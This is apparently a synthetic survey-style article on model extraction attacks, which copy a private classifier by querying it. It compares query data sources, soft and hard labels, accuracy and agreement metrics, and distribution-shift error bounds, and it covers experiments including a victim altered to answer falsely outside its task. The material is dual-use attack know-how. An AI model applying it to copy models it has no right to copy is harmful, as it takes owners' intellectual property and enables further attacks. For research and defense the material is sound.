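# How the choice of query data affects model extraction: training data, seed sets, public images and unlabeled samples

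## What the attacker needs to know and how a copy is scored

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack that copies a machine learning model that its owner keeps private but lets other people use, usually through an online service. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records the answers and trains a second model on them. The private model is called the victim and the copy is called the surrogate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes extraction from the theft of a model file, because extraction requires no direct access to the victim's weights, architecture or training data.

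*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) traces model extraction to Tramèr and colleagues (2016), whose attacker had the victim label a dataset and then trained a model to match the labels. Image classifiers have since become the usual test case. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behavior, 47 of which attack image classifiers.

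### The extraction loop

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) trained a victim model to sort small color photographs into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They used the 50,000 labeled training images of CIFAR-10, a public research dataset. The victim correctly classified 95.75% of the dataset's 10,000 separate test images.

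The attacker first gathers a pool of unlabeled images, then picks as many as the query budget allows, say 5,000, and sends them to the victim one by one. These images and the victim's answers make up the query set. The attacker trains the surrogate on this set, just as the owner trained the victim on human labels. Finally, the surrogate is tested on images that neither model has trained on.

What the victim returns can vary. A hard label names only the most likely class, for instance "cat". A soft label gives a probability for every class, for instance cat 0.6, dog 0.3, deer 0.1 and zero for the rest. The difference shows in the quantity that training tries to make small, the cross-entropy between the victim's answer *v* and the surrogate's probabilities *s*:

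$$H(v,s) = -\sum_{k} v_k \log s_k$$

With the hard label this reduces to −log *s*(cat). The surrogate learns to put its weight on "cat" but learns nothing about how the victim weighted the other classes. With the soft label the sum has three terms and is smallest when the surrogate reproduces all three numbers, so the surrogate also learns from the same query that this cat looks somewhat like a dog. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, earlier studies got better copies from probabilities than from labels alone.

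Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of output: the top label, the top label with its score, the scores of the best few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw values from which the victim computes its scores. Some services also return explanations, such as a map of the pixels that mattered most. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, object that researchers call all of these settings "black-box", although an attacker who receives the full input gradient (how the output shifts as each pixel changes) learns far more per query than one who receives only a class name. Extraction results are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each victim returned.

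### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true label. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which surrogate and victim give the same label, right or wrong. Jagielski and colleagues define both as probabilities. Write *O* for the victim and *Ô* for the surrogate, each of which returns a list of class probabilities; arg max picks the most likely class. Then

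$$\text{Accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big(\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y\big)$$

$$\text{Agreement} = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big(\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)\big)$$

Here *D_A* is the distribution of real inputs *x* with their true labels *y*, and *D_F* is the distribution of inputs the attacker cares about. In practice, researchers count matches on a finite test set. An attacker can measure agreement without the true labels that accuracy requires, but has to make further queries to do so.

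In a hypothetical test of ten images, the victim gets three wrong. Surrogate A makes the same three mistakes and no others, while surrogate B gets those three images right but misclassifies a different one. Surrogate B is therefore more accurate than A, even though it agrees with the victim less often.

| True label | Victim | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane |
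| automobile | automobile | automobile | automobile |
| bird | bird | bird | airplane |
| cat | dog | dog | cat |
| deer | horse | horse | deer |
| dog | dog | dog | dog |
| frog | frog | frog | frog |
| horse | horse | horse | horse |
| ship | ship | ship | ship |
| truck | automobile | automobile | truck |
| **Accuracy** | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **Agreement with victim** | | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

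B classifies more accurately than A but copies the victim less closely. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains that the better choice depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants to stop paying for the service needs correct answers and will choose B. An attacker preparing a further attack needs A, because adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, are more likely to work on the victim if the surrogate shares its weaknesses. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, also works better on a surrogate that closely reproduces the victim's confidence.

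The victim's accuracy limits how far a surrogate's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the victim, so the two scores are similar for a strong victim on an easy task. The models must disagree on any image where exactly one of them is right, so agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between their accuracies. They must agree where both are right, so agreement cannot fall below the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. Jagielski and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 surrogate on 4,000 answers and reached 86.51% accuracy. The victim's accuracy was 95.75%, so agreement had to be between roughly 82% and 91%, and they measured 87.37%.

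Recent measurements fit this. *ADS-C* (2026) proposes a defense that distorts the victim's answers without changing the top class. Without the defense, surrogates agreed with the victim on 83% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 49% of inputs from CIFAR-100, a similar but harder dataset with 100 classes. With the defense, agreement dropped to 52% and 31%, and accuracy fell along with it.

Even under ideal conditions, this kind of attack cannot produce a copy that always agrees with the victim. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's exact training setup for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray images of clothing, and varied only the starting weights and the order in which images arrive. When both differed from the victim's, agreement on ordinary test images was 93.4%. When both were identical, it was still no more than 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations. On images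 of random noise, the same surrogates agreed with the victim only 60.2% and 65.7% of the time, respectively. An agreement score is therefore specific to the inputs used to measure it, and a score in the low nineties may be as good as retraining the victim from scratch would give.

Papers report these measures inconsistently. Oliynyk and colleagues found no metric that all 47 papers use. Accuracy is the most common, although it means little unless the victim's accuracy is also reported, and agreement is often missing. Some papers add transferability, the share of adversarial examples that fool both models. Larger alterations fool models more easily, and the permitted size ranges from 0.01 to 0.9 across the twelve papers they compared. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* measures the match with R², a statistic for numerical outputs that cannot be compared with a percentage of matching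 labels.

### What data the attacker holds

Every attacker has to know what form of input the victim accepts, in the running example a color image of 32 by 32 pixels. Class names matter less, since the attacker can usually learn them from the answers; Jagielski and colleagues consider the input format the harder thing to find out. Beyond that, the assumptions about data run from strong to weak:

1. **Part of the victim's training set.** The attacker holds some or all of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, without their labels. This presupposes knowing which data the owner used and being able to obtain it, which is conceivable if the owner drew on a public collection. Jagielski and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 attacker the whole set.
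2. **Other in-distribution data.** These are images from the same source that the victim never trained on, such as a part of CIFAR-10 that the owner left out. The attacker need not know the training images but must understand the task well enough to find pictures with the same subjects, framing and quality.
3. **A small seed set.** The attacker has perhaps ten real images of each class and computes further queries from them. This still requires knowing the classes and having a natural example of each. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, place here the attacks that alter a limited number of task images to trace the victim's decision boundary, the border in input space where its answer changes from one class to another.
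4. **Unrelated public data.** The attacker downloads a large general collection such as ImageNet and sends images from it, whatever they show. Knowledge of the victim's classes helps but is not necessary.
5. **No data.** The attacker generates the inputs, typically with a second neural network that turns random numbers into images. Only the input format has to be known in advance.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that data from the victim's own domain usually gives the closest copies, and that an attacker without any real data needs more queries and computation and may still end up with a worse copy.

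Surveys use broader categories. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) sorts query data into four groups: original, problem-domain, non-problem-domain and artificial. Oliynyk and colleagues keep nearly the same four and explain that problem-domain data shares the training set's subject but not its distribution. Photographs of dogs and ships from another website would be an example. Strictly, these are out-of-distribution, a label that Shafran and colleagues apply to all data from outside the victim's training distribution. The label therefore covers both data similar to the training set and pure noise, and an experiment's results can depend heavily on which it used.

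Researchers also disagree about where one category of query data ends and another begins. If a researcher trains the victim on half of a dataset and gives the attacker the other half, some authors call the attacker's half original data and others do not. A supposedly unrelated collection may contain the victim's classes, as ImageNet does when the victim classifies dogs. Some authors remove the overlap, while others leave it in and report its size. Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries with public images, appears under both problem-domain and non-problem-domain attacks in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, but only under non-problem-domain attacks in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues.

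The "no data" label is the least reliable, because many attacks with that label start from an image generator trained on real pictures. A surrogate that starts from pre-trained weights also uses outside data indirectly, and 29 of the 47 papers do not mention which weights their surrogate started from.

All this makes it risky to rank data sources by comparing the best scores from different papers. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by data, type of output and whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture, which gives 24 combinations. They regard attacks as comparable only within a combination, but no combination has more than 11 papers and a quarter have none. Shafran and colleagues add that published attacks tend to change both the data and the method of choosing queries, so readers can't tell which change produced the gain. Experiments that change only the query source provide sounder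 evidence.

### Three kinds of cost

Shafran and colleagues divide the cost of producing a model into collecting data, labeling it and training. An attacker faces the same three items, except that queries to the victim take the place of human labelers. Extraction pays off, on their account, if

$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) < n\,(p + c)$$

where *n* is the number of inputs the owner labeled, *p* the price of a label and *c* the cost of collecting one input, and the subscript *a* marks the attacker's figures. They work this out in dollars for CIFAR-10. The formula explains why the source of the queries matters economically. Generated images cost nothing to collect, so *c_a* is zero, but *n_a* may become enormous. Images from the victim's own domain keep *n_a* small and may be expensive or impossible to get.

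Neither side of the inequality includes the cost of training. Oliynyk and colleagues note the same omission in papers on attacks against commercial services, which reported what the queries cost but not the cost of training the surrogate or finding a suitable architecture and settings. This omission alone can make an attack look cheap, particularly if the attack trains a generator alongside the surrogate.

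The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attacker can send, which may be well above the number after which the surrogate stops improving. Papers often report one of these numbers where the other would be more informative. Some attackers also have the victim label a separate set of images to check progress during training, and those queries should be included in the total.

Query budgets can be compared by dividing the number of queries by the number of images in the victim's training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 5,000 queries give a ratio of 0.1. Most experiments in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues have ratios between 0.01 and 1, while attacks that use millions of queries and no real data need a ratio of at least 100. Real services may allow far fewer queries. The review cites a 2024 survey of practitioners in which most deployed models could not be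 queried from outside at all and some accepted fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries, although unlimited access was also a frequent answer.

### The datasets

CIFAR-10 is the most common test dataset, used in 38 of the 47 papers. MNIST, used in 21, consists of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) also has ten digit classes, but its images are cropped from color photographs. Jagielski and colleagues report that it has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. GTSRB (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) contains photographs of traffic signs to be classified by type.

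ImageNet is much larger, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, each image consists of 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Model extraction papers use ImageNet both as a task for the victim and as a convenient source of public images for querying victims with other tasks. MNLI is a text dataset of English sentence pairs, and the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

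An attack that works on one of these datasets may fail on another. Oliynyk and colleagues report that attacks generally do better on MNIST than on GTSRB, SVHN or CIFAR-10, and they cite one that queries with noise and works on MNIST classifiers but fails on CIFAR-10. None of the 47 papers attacked a vision transformer or the other newer architectures that led the CIFAR-10 rankings at the time, so most published scores are for small images and older networks.

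## Why the source of the queries limits what the copy learns

An attacker trains the surrogate on the victim's outputs for a set of queries, but wants it to work on the inputs the owner built the victim to handle. If the queries differ from those inputs, the surrogate can match the victim almost perfectly on the queries and still do badly at the task.

### A bound on the error

Suppose the attacker draws queries at random from the pool. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of drawing input *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the same input turns up in the task. Training adjusts the surrogate to reduce its average loss over the queries,

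$$L_q = \sum_x q(x)\,H\big(v(x), s(x)\big)$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer *v*(*x*) and the surrogate's answer *s*(*x*). In practice the attacker averages over the inputs actually sent. The surrogate's performance at the task is an average over *p* instead. Let *e*(*x*) equal 1 if the two models name different classes for *x*, and 0 if they name the same one. The rate of disagreement is *E_q* = Σ *q*(*x*)*e*(*x*) on the pool and *E_p* = Σ *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) on the task. Multiplying and dividing each term of *E_p* by *q*(*x*) gives

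$$E_p = \sum_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot E_q$$

because replacing every ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum. Disagreement on the task is therefore at most the largest value of *p*/*q* times disagreement on the pool. The surrogate's accuracy can fall below the victim's by no more than *E_p*.

The bound is useless when the task includes a kind of input that *q* doesn't cover. The ratio is then infinite, and even perfect agreement on the pool guarantees nothing about those inputs.

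Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, proved a more general version for models that learn from one source of data and make predictions on another. They measure the mismatch with a family of divergences indexed by a number α, and the bound above is the limit as α goes to infinity. For α = 2 their result becomes

$$E_p \le \sqrt{E_q \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}}$$

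This form is more useful when the ratio is extreme only for rare inputs. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of the task and a millionth of the pool, while everything else occurs in proportion. The largest ratio is 1,000, so 1% disagreement on the pool gives a limit of 1,000%, which is uninformative because disagreement cannot exceed 100%. With α = 2 the limit is about 14%. Both forms describe a worst case. Mansour and colleagues show that it can nearly occur by constructing, for two models that disagree somewhere, a task that puts extra weight on the inputs where they disagree.

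### A worked example

Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are vehicles, so vehicles make up 4,000 of the 10,000 test images. If a pool had the same kinds of pictures but only 2% showed vehicles, the ratio *p*/*q* would be 0.40/0.02 = 20 for vehicles and 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61, for animals. A random sample of 5,000 queries from this pool would contain about 100 vehicles, compared with about 2,000 in the same number of images drawn from the task.

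The attacker checks the surrogate on another 5,000 images from the pool and finds 50 disagreements with the victim, a rate of 1%. If all 50 are vehicles, the models disagree on half the vehicles in the sample. On the test set they would disagree on about 2,000 of the 4,000 vehicles, which is 20% of all test images and the most the bound allows. If all 50 are animals, they would disagree on only about 0.6% of the test set. The pool rate is 1% in both cases. If the pool had no vehicles, the models could agree on every pool image and still disagree on 40% of the test set.

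Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, measured what happens when the images used for distillation leave out whole classes. In knowledge distillation, the owner of a large model (the teacher) trains a smaller one (the student) on the teacher's answers. This resembles extraction, with the teacher as victim and the student as surrogate. Nayak and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher with about 10,000 images each time and varied how many of the ten classes the images covered.

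| Classes covered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student accuracy, CIFAR-10 training images | 19.56% | 34.50% | 46.08% | 58.94% | 71.24% |
| Student accuracy, unrelated images | 23.36% | 26.51% | 32.08% | 39.06% | 44.42% |

With training images from only two of the ten classes, the student scored 19.56% on a test set where those classes make up about 20%, so it had learned almost nothing about the other eight. The student was also trained on unrelated images from SVHN and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with each image counted toward the class the teacher ranked first. With unrelated images from two classes, the student scored slightly more than 20%, so it must have recognized some objects from classes that the teacher had never ranked first. When all ten classes were covered, though, unrelated images were far less effective than the same number of training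 images.

### When unrelated inputs still help

The bound gives no information for many real query sources. CIFAR-10 contains no photographs of house numbers, so the ratio is infinite on the entire CIFAR-10 task when an attacker queries only with SVHN. SVHN queries still produce surrogates that do far better than guessing. The bound must hold for every possible surrogate, including one that matches the victim on the queries and behaves arbitrarily everywhere else. A trained network usually extends the pattern it learned from the queries, which helps when the victim follows the same pattern on the task.

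Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that divides a plane into two classes along the line *y* = α*x*. (The slope α is unrelated to the α above.) The task covers only the strip where *x* is between 20 and 80. The attacker can query anywhere from 0 to 100 but does not know where the strip begins or ends.

In the simplest case, one line separates the classes across the whole range. The attacker has to estimate only the slope, and two points are enough. Those points can lie outside the strip, since the boundary there is the same line.

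Next, Shafran and colleagues give the classifier a different line on each side of the strip, each with its own slope and intercept. The attacker now has to estimate five numbers and needs at least six points. Adding more lines outside the strip raises this to nine numbers and ten points. The classifier behaves the same on the task in all three cases, but the attacker can no longer work out the line inside the strip from points outside it. An attacker who cannot locate the strip has to map the whole classifier.

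These counts are best read as a comparison of difficulty. A hard label shows only which side of a line a point lies on, so placing even one line precisely would take more queries. Shafran and colleagues argue that large networks resemble the later cases, because their boundary in one place may not reveal much about it elsewhere. How far this is true of an ordinary victim model depends on the task and has to be tested.

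### What soft labels add on unrelated inputs

Suppose the attacker sends a house number to a CIFAR-10 victim, which answers truck 0.60, automobile 0.30, ship 0.09 and frog 0.01. The picture shows none of these, and the hard label "truck" would be of little use. The soft label also places the image close to the border between truck and automobile and far from frog. A network computes such probabilities from raw scores, called logits, and the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

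$$\log\frac{v_a}{v_b} = z_a - z_b$$

The victim thus scores truck 0.69 higher than automobile and 4.09 higher than frog. Over thousands of house numbers, the scores for truck and automobile may rise and fall together. A surrogate that reproduces this pattern has learned that the victim treats the two classes as similar, without seeing images of either. It can learn this only through visual features that house numbers share with vehicles, such as edges and corners. The queries don't test how the victim responds to features that never appear in them.

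*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) uses the same relation to recover the logits. It takes the logarithm of every probability and subtracts their average, which removes a constant that differs from image to image. *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service* (Truong, 2021) reports an average error of about 0.00001 for one victim model, compared with 4.98 without the subtraction. A service that returns all its probabilities in full precision therefore reveals nearly as much as one that returns raw scores.

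The attacker can also apply a temperature, a standard technique in distillation that divides the logits by a number τ so that small probabilities count for more in training. The attacker doesn't need the logits to do this, because raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect. With τ = 2, the answer above becomes truck 0.45, automobile 0.32, ship 0.17 and frog 0.06.

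Soft labels seem to matter more the further the queries are from the task. Shafran and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 attacker 1% of the training images and used random images for the rest of the queries. Soft labels raised the copy's accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. When SVHN images replaced the random ones, soft labels raised accuracy from 68.14% to 75.33%. With 10% of the training images plus random ones, they added little more than a percentage point.

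In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) found a similar difference in students of a CIFAR-10 teacher. On the teacher's training images, hard labels gave 96.09% and soft labels 95.98%. On abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs called shaders, hard labels gave 91.68% and soft labels 94.02%, so hard labels alone still transferred most of what the student learned.

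### Moving the queries away from the task

Truong and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly by turning CIFAR-10 images gradually into images from another dataset. Each query was a pixel-by-pixel blend of a target image *x_t* from CIFAR-10 and an image *x_s* from the other dataset:

$$x_{in} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s$$

At λ = 0 the queries are all CIFAR-10 images, and at λ = 1 they all come from the other dataset, either SVHN or MNIST. Truong and colleagues report that the surrogate's accuracy falls as the queries move away from CIFAR-10. With unmixed query sets of at most 50,000 distinct images, the surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy on queries from CIFAR-10 itself, 66.6% on SVHN and 37.2% on MNIST, compared with the victim's 95.5%. CIFAR-100, whose images come from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, gave 93.5%. Random noise gave 10.0%, no better than guessing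 among ten classes.

The blending experiment differs from adding unrelated images to a pool. If the attacker leaves every image intact and replaces a share λ of the CIFAR-10 images with SVHN images, the query distribution *q* is at least (1 − λ)*p* everywhere on the task, so *p*/*q* cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ). Even with nine unrelated images for every relevant one, the largest ratio is 10. Blending sets no such limit, because it alters every query. At λ = 0.5, each image looks like a double exposure and belongs to neither dataset. The curve therefore shows the effect of making every query less like the task, and it can't be used to predict the accuracy of a copy trained on a mixed pool.

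The query data's distance from the task also matters less when the task is easy. Truong and colleagues repeated the unmixed comparison with an SVHN victim of 96.2% accuracy. The surrogate reached 96.0% with CIFAR-10 queries, 89.5% with MNIST and 84.1% with random noise. Photographs of animals and vehicles were enough to copy a digit classifier almost completely, while photographs of digits copied the animal and vehicle classifier poorly. When they used SVHN images from only five of the ten digit classes, the surrogate still reached 96.1%, in sharp contrast to Nayak and colleagues' result for missing CIFAR-10 classes. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference between their two victims to the simpler features that digits require. The greater variety of CIFAR-10 images may also contribute, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

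### Distillation with arbitrary images

In the broadest comparison, Frank and Davis trained teachers on six datasets and distilled each teacher with up to twelve kinds of image, using at most 50,000 images at a time. The table gives the accuracy of one student architecture, ResNet18, for four of the teachers. Aircraft is a dataset of airplane photographs, which the teacher classifies by airplane model.

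| Images used for distillation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training images | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% | 89.62% |
| ImageNet, classes outside the task | 94.69% | 76.66% | 59.44% | 83.91% |
| Food photographs | 93.24% | 71.45% | 40.08% | 70.54% |
| Shader patterns | 94.02% | 73.27% | 56.89% | 69.21% |
| Randomly placed colored shapes | 92.08% | 66.02% | 28.03% | 40.71% |
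| Noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% | 1.11% |
| *Teacher's own accuracy* | *95.48%* | *77.45%* | *65.66%* | *91.27%* |

Almost any varied set of images works for extracting a CIFAR-10 model. The choice of images matters much more when there are more classes or the differences between them are finer, so CIFAR-10 results alone would make unrelated images seem a better substitute for the training data than they are.

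Stronger teachers also widen the gap. When Frank and Davis distilled a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the student scored 97.51% with the original images and 83.30% with shader patterns. Tripling the training time raised the shader result by more than 7 points. They conclude that a complex teacher mainly slows distillation, though they tested longer training with only two teachers.

Resemblance to the task does not fully explain the results. Airplane photographs should suit a CIFAR-10 teacher better than shader patterns, since airplane is one of its classes, but they produced a student with 11.39% accuracy. Frank and Davis point to class balance, which they measure from the teacher's answers. If *c_k* is the share of images that the teacher assigns to class *k*, and there are *K* classes, the balance is

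$$B = \frac{-\sum_k c_k \log c_k}{\log K}$$

*B* equals 1 when the teacher predicts every class equally often and 0 when it always predicts the same one. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, *B* was 0.999 on its training images, 0.939 on shader patterns and 0.116 on airplane photographs. The airplane set was also much smaller, with fewer than 4,000 images, so imbalance may not fully explain why the copy failed.

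Balance is more useful for ruling out very poor query sets than for ranking good ones. Food photographs had a lower balance score than colored shapes (0.711 versus 0.801) but gave a better CIFAR-10 student. For the Aircraft teacher, shader patterns were more balanced than the unrelated ImageNet classes but gave a student almost 15 points worse. Frank and Davis therefore also recommend varied images that cover as much of each class's region as possible, including areas near the boundaries.

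Nayak and colleagues had already proposed balancing the classes as a remedy. They used the teacher to classify unrelated images one at a time and kept each image only if its class was not yet full. The clearest test used random noise, because the images were of the same kind before and after balancing. Balancing raised the student's accuracy from 14.38% to 31.30% with a CIFAR-10 teacher and from 33.49% to 70.15% with a Fashion-MNIST teacher.

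The result for natural images is harder to interpret. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 40.46% with SVHN alone to 64.90% with a balanced set, but the balanced set included images from TinyImageNet, which gave 66.94% on its own without balancing. Much of the gain could thus come from better images. Still, query images don't have to share classes with CIFAR-10 to be useful. In runs with augmentation (random alterations such as rotation and flipping), SVHN balanced with celebrity faces gave 75.87%, compared with 79.19% for SVHN with TinyImageNet.

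### What carries over to extraction

In both distillation studies, the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities alone, so the finding that unrelated images can transfer a classifier should also hold for an attacker who receives full soft labels. The main difference is that every answer counts against the attacker's query budget, while an owner can run the teacher as often as necessary.

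The shader result depends heavily on this freedom. Frank and Davis augment the images throughout training and blend pairs of them, and the teacher scores the altered versions. Over 400 passes through 50,000 images, the teacher gives 20 million answers. Without augmentation or blending, a student trained on shader patterns reached only 31.84% accuracy, compared with 87.33% for one trained on CIFAR-10 images. That comparison is closer to the situation of an attacker with 50,000 queries, and it shows a far larger advantage for in-distribution data than the table does.

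Balancing the classes also takes more queries than the size of the final training set suggests, because the teacher must classify every candidate image, including those later discarded. If an attacker wants 5,000 images per class and the teacher assigns one class to only 0.1% of candidates, filling that class takes about 5 million queries. Frank and Davis also select their shader, shape and noise images by the teacher's answers, so an attacker would have to send more than the 50,000 images they train on.

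Many distillation methods match the teacher's internal features or use statistics stored inside it, so an attacker without access to the victim's internals cannot use them. Frank and Davis improved poor image sets by altering each image in small steps until the teacher's answer changed. This raised the CIFAR-10 student trained on airplane photographs from 11.39% to 88.14%. The procedure ordinarily relies on the teacher's gradients, which an attacker would have to estimate from further queries.

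Researchers can also tune training settings by measuring the copy's accuracy on the task. An attacker who holds only unrelated images cannot do this and may pick worse settings. Truong and colleagues tried several temperatures and two training schedules, and the 66.6% for SVHN queries is their best result. Frank and Davis also chose the temperature by experiment, settling on 2 for general image collections and 20 for specialized and synthetic ones. Partly because of such choices, results vary widely even for what is called the same source. Noise with roughly the same pixel statistics gave 10.0% in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Truong and colleagues and 69.24% in that of Frank and Davis, who balanced and augmented it.

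## Attackers who hold the victim's training data or data like it

An attacker who queries with part of the victim's training set avoids the mismatch between pool and task, so the ratio *p*/*q* is 1 and the number of answers is the main limit on the surrogate. In a 2024 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Shafran and colleagues used such an attacker to find out how much of extraction's reported success comes from the attacker's starting data.

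### Querying with part of the training set

Shafran and colleagues' baseline attacker holds a random part of the victim's training set, without labels, and queries the victim with only those inputs. The victim returns the probability of every class. For MNLI, the victim is BERT, a language model already trained on general text, which they then trained on MNLI's sentence pairs.

| Share of the training set queried | Surrogate accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Surrogate accuracy, MNLI |
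|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *95.54%* | *83.64%* |

With a tenth of the data, the surrogate falls 16.3 points short of the victim on CIFAR-10 but only 5.8 points short on MNLI. The MNLI attack uses more queries, though, since a tenth of MNLI is about 39,000 sentence pairs and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. Pre-training probably helps too, because a surrogate that starts from a public language model already handles English and needs the victim's answers only for the final task.

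The figures also depend on how the attacker trains the surrogate. Jagielski and colleagues got a more accurate CIFAR-10 surrogate from only 4,000 answers. Easier tasks need less data. 5% of the training set was enough to copy an SVHN victim and a victim that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Smaller and larger CIFAR-10 victims, with accuracies of 94.22% and 93.72%, were about as easy to copy as the original.

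### Adding inputs from elsewhere

Shafran and colleagues then set the query budget to the size of the training set and used other inputs for the queries that the attacker's own data didn't cover. For CIFAR-10, these were random images or images from SVHN or CIFAR-100. For MNLI, they were strings of random letters, random sequences of real words, or sentences from Wikipedia. They also tried images from a generator, and raised the budget to 20 million queries for that test.

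For a CIFAR-10 attacker with 1% of the training set, or 500 images, the extra queries raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. For an attacker with 50% of the training set, they added at most 1.4 points, but this was about two fifths of the 3.45-point gap between the surrogate and the victim before the extra queries.

Additional training images helped the attacker more than a larger number of random images. When the attacker held 10% of the training set (5,000 images), adding 45,000 random images raised accuracy from 79.21% to 82.56%. Adding 20,000 more training images instead, which brought the attacker's share to 50%, raised it to 92.09%. Sending more of the extra inputs gave diminishing returns in most tests.

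Shafran and colleagues found the same pattern with victims that classify indoor scenes, bird species and everyday objects, using ImageNet photographs as the extra queries. The photographs helped most when the attacker had little training data, especially for scenes and objects. They suspect that ImageNet closely resembles those two tasks.

### A victim that answers falsely outside its task

Extra inputs can help only if the victim's answers to them reveal something about the task. Shafran and colleagues tested how much the published attacks rely on this by building a victim designed to give misleading answers to inputs outside the task.

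The altered victim computes its ordinary answer with a temperature of 2, which makes the answer less confident. If the probability of the top class exceeds a threshold τ, the victim returns that answer. Otherwise it finds which of several reference points is most similar to the input, uses a fixed rule to switch to a different class, and returns plausible scores for that class. Similar inputs usually get the same false class, so the false answers form a pattern that a surrogate can learn.

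The temperature is essential. At the ordinary temperature, the CIFAR-10 victim was more than 90% confident on 59% of random images, so a 90% threshold would let most of them through. At a temperature of 2, only 0.00001% passed.

The attacker kept its share of the training set and could send as many additional queries as the training set has inputs, or 20 million if the queries were generated images. Against the altered victim, the surrogate's accuracy fell toward that of a baseline attacker who sends no extra queries, and sometimes below it. Attackers with the least training data lost the most accuracy. In a run with SVHN images, the surrogate matched the false answers more often than chance, which means it had used part of its capacity to learn them.

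The alteration also harms the victim, because it catches real task inputs on which the victim is unsure:

| Threshold τ | CIFAR-10 test images answered falsely | Victim accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Victim accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 95.5% | 83.6% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% |

At a threshold of 95%, the CIFAR-10 victim is no longer a good classifier, and even a faithful copy would be no better. Part of the surrogate's drop in accuracy at high thresholds may therefore be unrelated to the extra queries. Lower thresholds give a fairer test, but the effect is weaker. Shafran and colleagues propose the alteration for measuring attacks and do not recommend it as a defense.

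On MNLI, the false answers did less damage when the extra queries were real words or Wikipedia sentences. These share so much vocabulary with the task that the victim answers them confidently, and therefore truthfully. The experiment shows that the benefit of outside data depends on how the victim responds to it. It doesn't show that ordinary victims give uninformative answers to such data, and the unaltered CIFAR-10 victim's answers were clearly informative.

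### Whether the victim supplies anything but labels

Shafran and colleagues tested how much the victim's labels help an attacker who already has good inputs. They trained the baseline surrogate on the same inputs with the victim's soft labels, its hard labels, or the dataset's true labels. The three surrogates were nearly equal in accuracy on CIFAR-10, MNLI, and the scene, bird and object datasets. They also learned at about the same speed when the attacker had 30% of the training set. Soft labels gave a small advantage when the attacker had only 5%.

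Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim serves as a "labeling oracle". It gives the attacker the labels a human annotator could have provided and little more information about the borders between classes.

The design of the comparison favors this conclusion, however. The baseline attacker queries with the victim's training images, and the owner trained the victim to give the true labels for those images. In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) trained 20 victims on four image datasets. All 20 classified their training images perfectly, although their accuracy on test images ranged from 52% to 92%. The hard labels that such a victim gives its training images are the true labels, and confident soft labels differ from them only slightly. On new images, the CIFAR-10 victim of Shafran and colleagues would be wrong about 4.5% of the time, and the three kinds of label would differ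 more.

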